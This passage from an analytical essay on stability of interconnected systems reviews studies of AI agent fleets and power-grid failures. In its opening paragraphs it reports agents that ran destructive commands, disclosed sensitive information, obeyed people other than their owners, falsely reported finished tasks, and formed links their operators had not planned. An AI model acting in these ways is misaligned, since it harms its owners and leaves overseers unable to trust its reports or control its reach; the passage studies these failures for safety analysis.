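Fleets of language-model agents have a shorter record. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes one of the more realistic experiments. The agents had persistent memory, email, file systems, Discord accounts and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with the agents or tried to mislead them. The paper documents eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands.

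Most of these were security failures, which a proof of stability would not have prevented. An agent can hand over a password while every measured quantity stays at its equilibrium. Three of the problems are more closely related to stability: uncontrolled use of computing resources, loss of service, and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. A practice can keep spreading only if each agent that picks it up passes it to more than one other on average. At an average of 0.8, the practice dies out after reaching about five agents in total, while at 1.2 it can spread through the whole fleet. Engineers could use a matrix of these averages like the gains in a small-gain test, but an exploratory study of eleven cases does not provide them.

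In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task, but the state of the computer contradicted the report. Control engineers would call this a measurement failure, and neither a statistical monitor nor a safety filter works when its measurements are wrong. An operator would have to check the result independently, for example by inspecting the file or measuring the voltage.

Persistent memory also makes the question of learning harder to answer, because a test of an agent on Monday may not reliably predict how it will behave on Friday, after others have written to it.

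*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) sorts the risks of interacting AI systems into a typology, based on examples from earlier literature and two hypothetical scenarios, one about a smart grid and one about social welfare. The typology can suggest what to look for, but hypothetical scenarios can't show how often any of these risks occurs. The paper also introduces a graphical language for drawing interacting AI systems, and a diagram of the links between them is a useful start for a stability analysis.

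A diagram of a system's interconnections may be incomplete. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had formed links with one another that their operators had not planned. Such links invalidate analyses that assume a known interconnection, including Šiljak's method, which covers only links the engineer has listed in advance.

### Evidence that would separate the positions

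These cases are too few to settle the dispute, and most of them are known because something went wrong. The cruise-control study is the main exception, since its researchers tested every car in the same way. For the others, there is usually no count of comparable occasions without a failure. Three mass disconnections in Virginia would imply a much higher failure rate if the area had 30 similar faults in that period than if it had 3,000. The lack of failures caused by online learning is also weak evidence that it is safe, because few operators have yet let a learning program control a large shared system.

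Investigators also rarely estimate gains, decay rates or regions of attraction after a failure, because their job is to find the cause and the remedy. The loop models above show that simple mechanisms could produce the observed behaviour, but almost any runaway event will fit some loop with a gain above one, so a good fit in hindsight should not be counted as a successful prediction.

Better records of every disturbance, including the uneventful ones, would help researchers. These would include measurements from all the owners on a common clock, the software version and protection settings in force, and every automatic or human intervention. Precise timing matters because, in NERC's review, the rule that counted dips makes sense only when one can see that three of them came within 16 seconds. Companies could keep their code private if they supplied the results of standard response tests,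 such as a record of what their equipment does when the voltage falls by 10%, 20% or 50%.

With such data, advocates of the three positions could make predictions before the next disturbance. For each line in a region, one team would give a probability distribution for the load that a fault would remove. Another would use bounds on the gains to predict the largest possible loss and whether the grid would recover. A third would propose limits on how equipment may respond, estimate their cost, and predict the largest loss with the limits in force. A single loss above a stated maximum would refute that team's bound, but testing the distributions would take many faults. Suppose the first team gave, for each line, a loss that a fault had only a 1% chance of exceeding. If four or more of 100 independent faults exceeded those levels, the forecasts would probably be wrong, because correct forecasts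 would miss that often only about 2% of the time.

Trials of learning controllers need a similar design. Operators could turn online learning on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others, keep the same safety limits throughout, and record how fast the system recovers from small, deliberate disturbances. Slower recovery in the weeks with learning on would show, before anything failed, that adaptation was reducing the stability margin.
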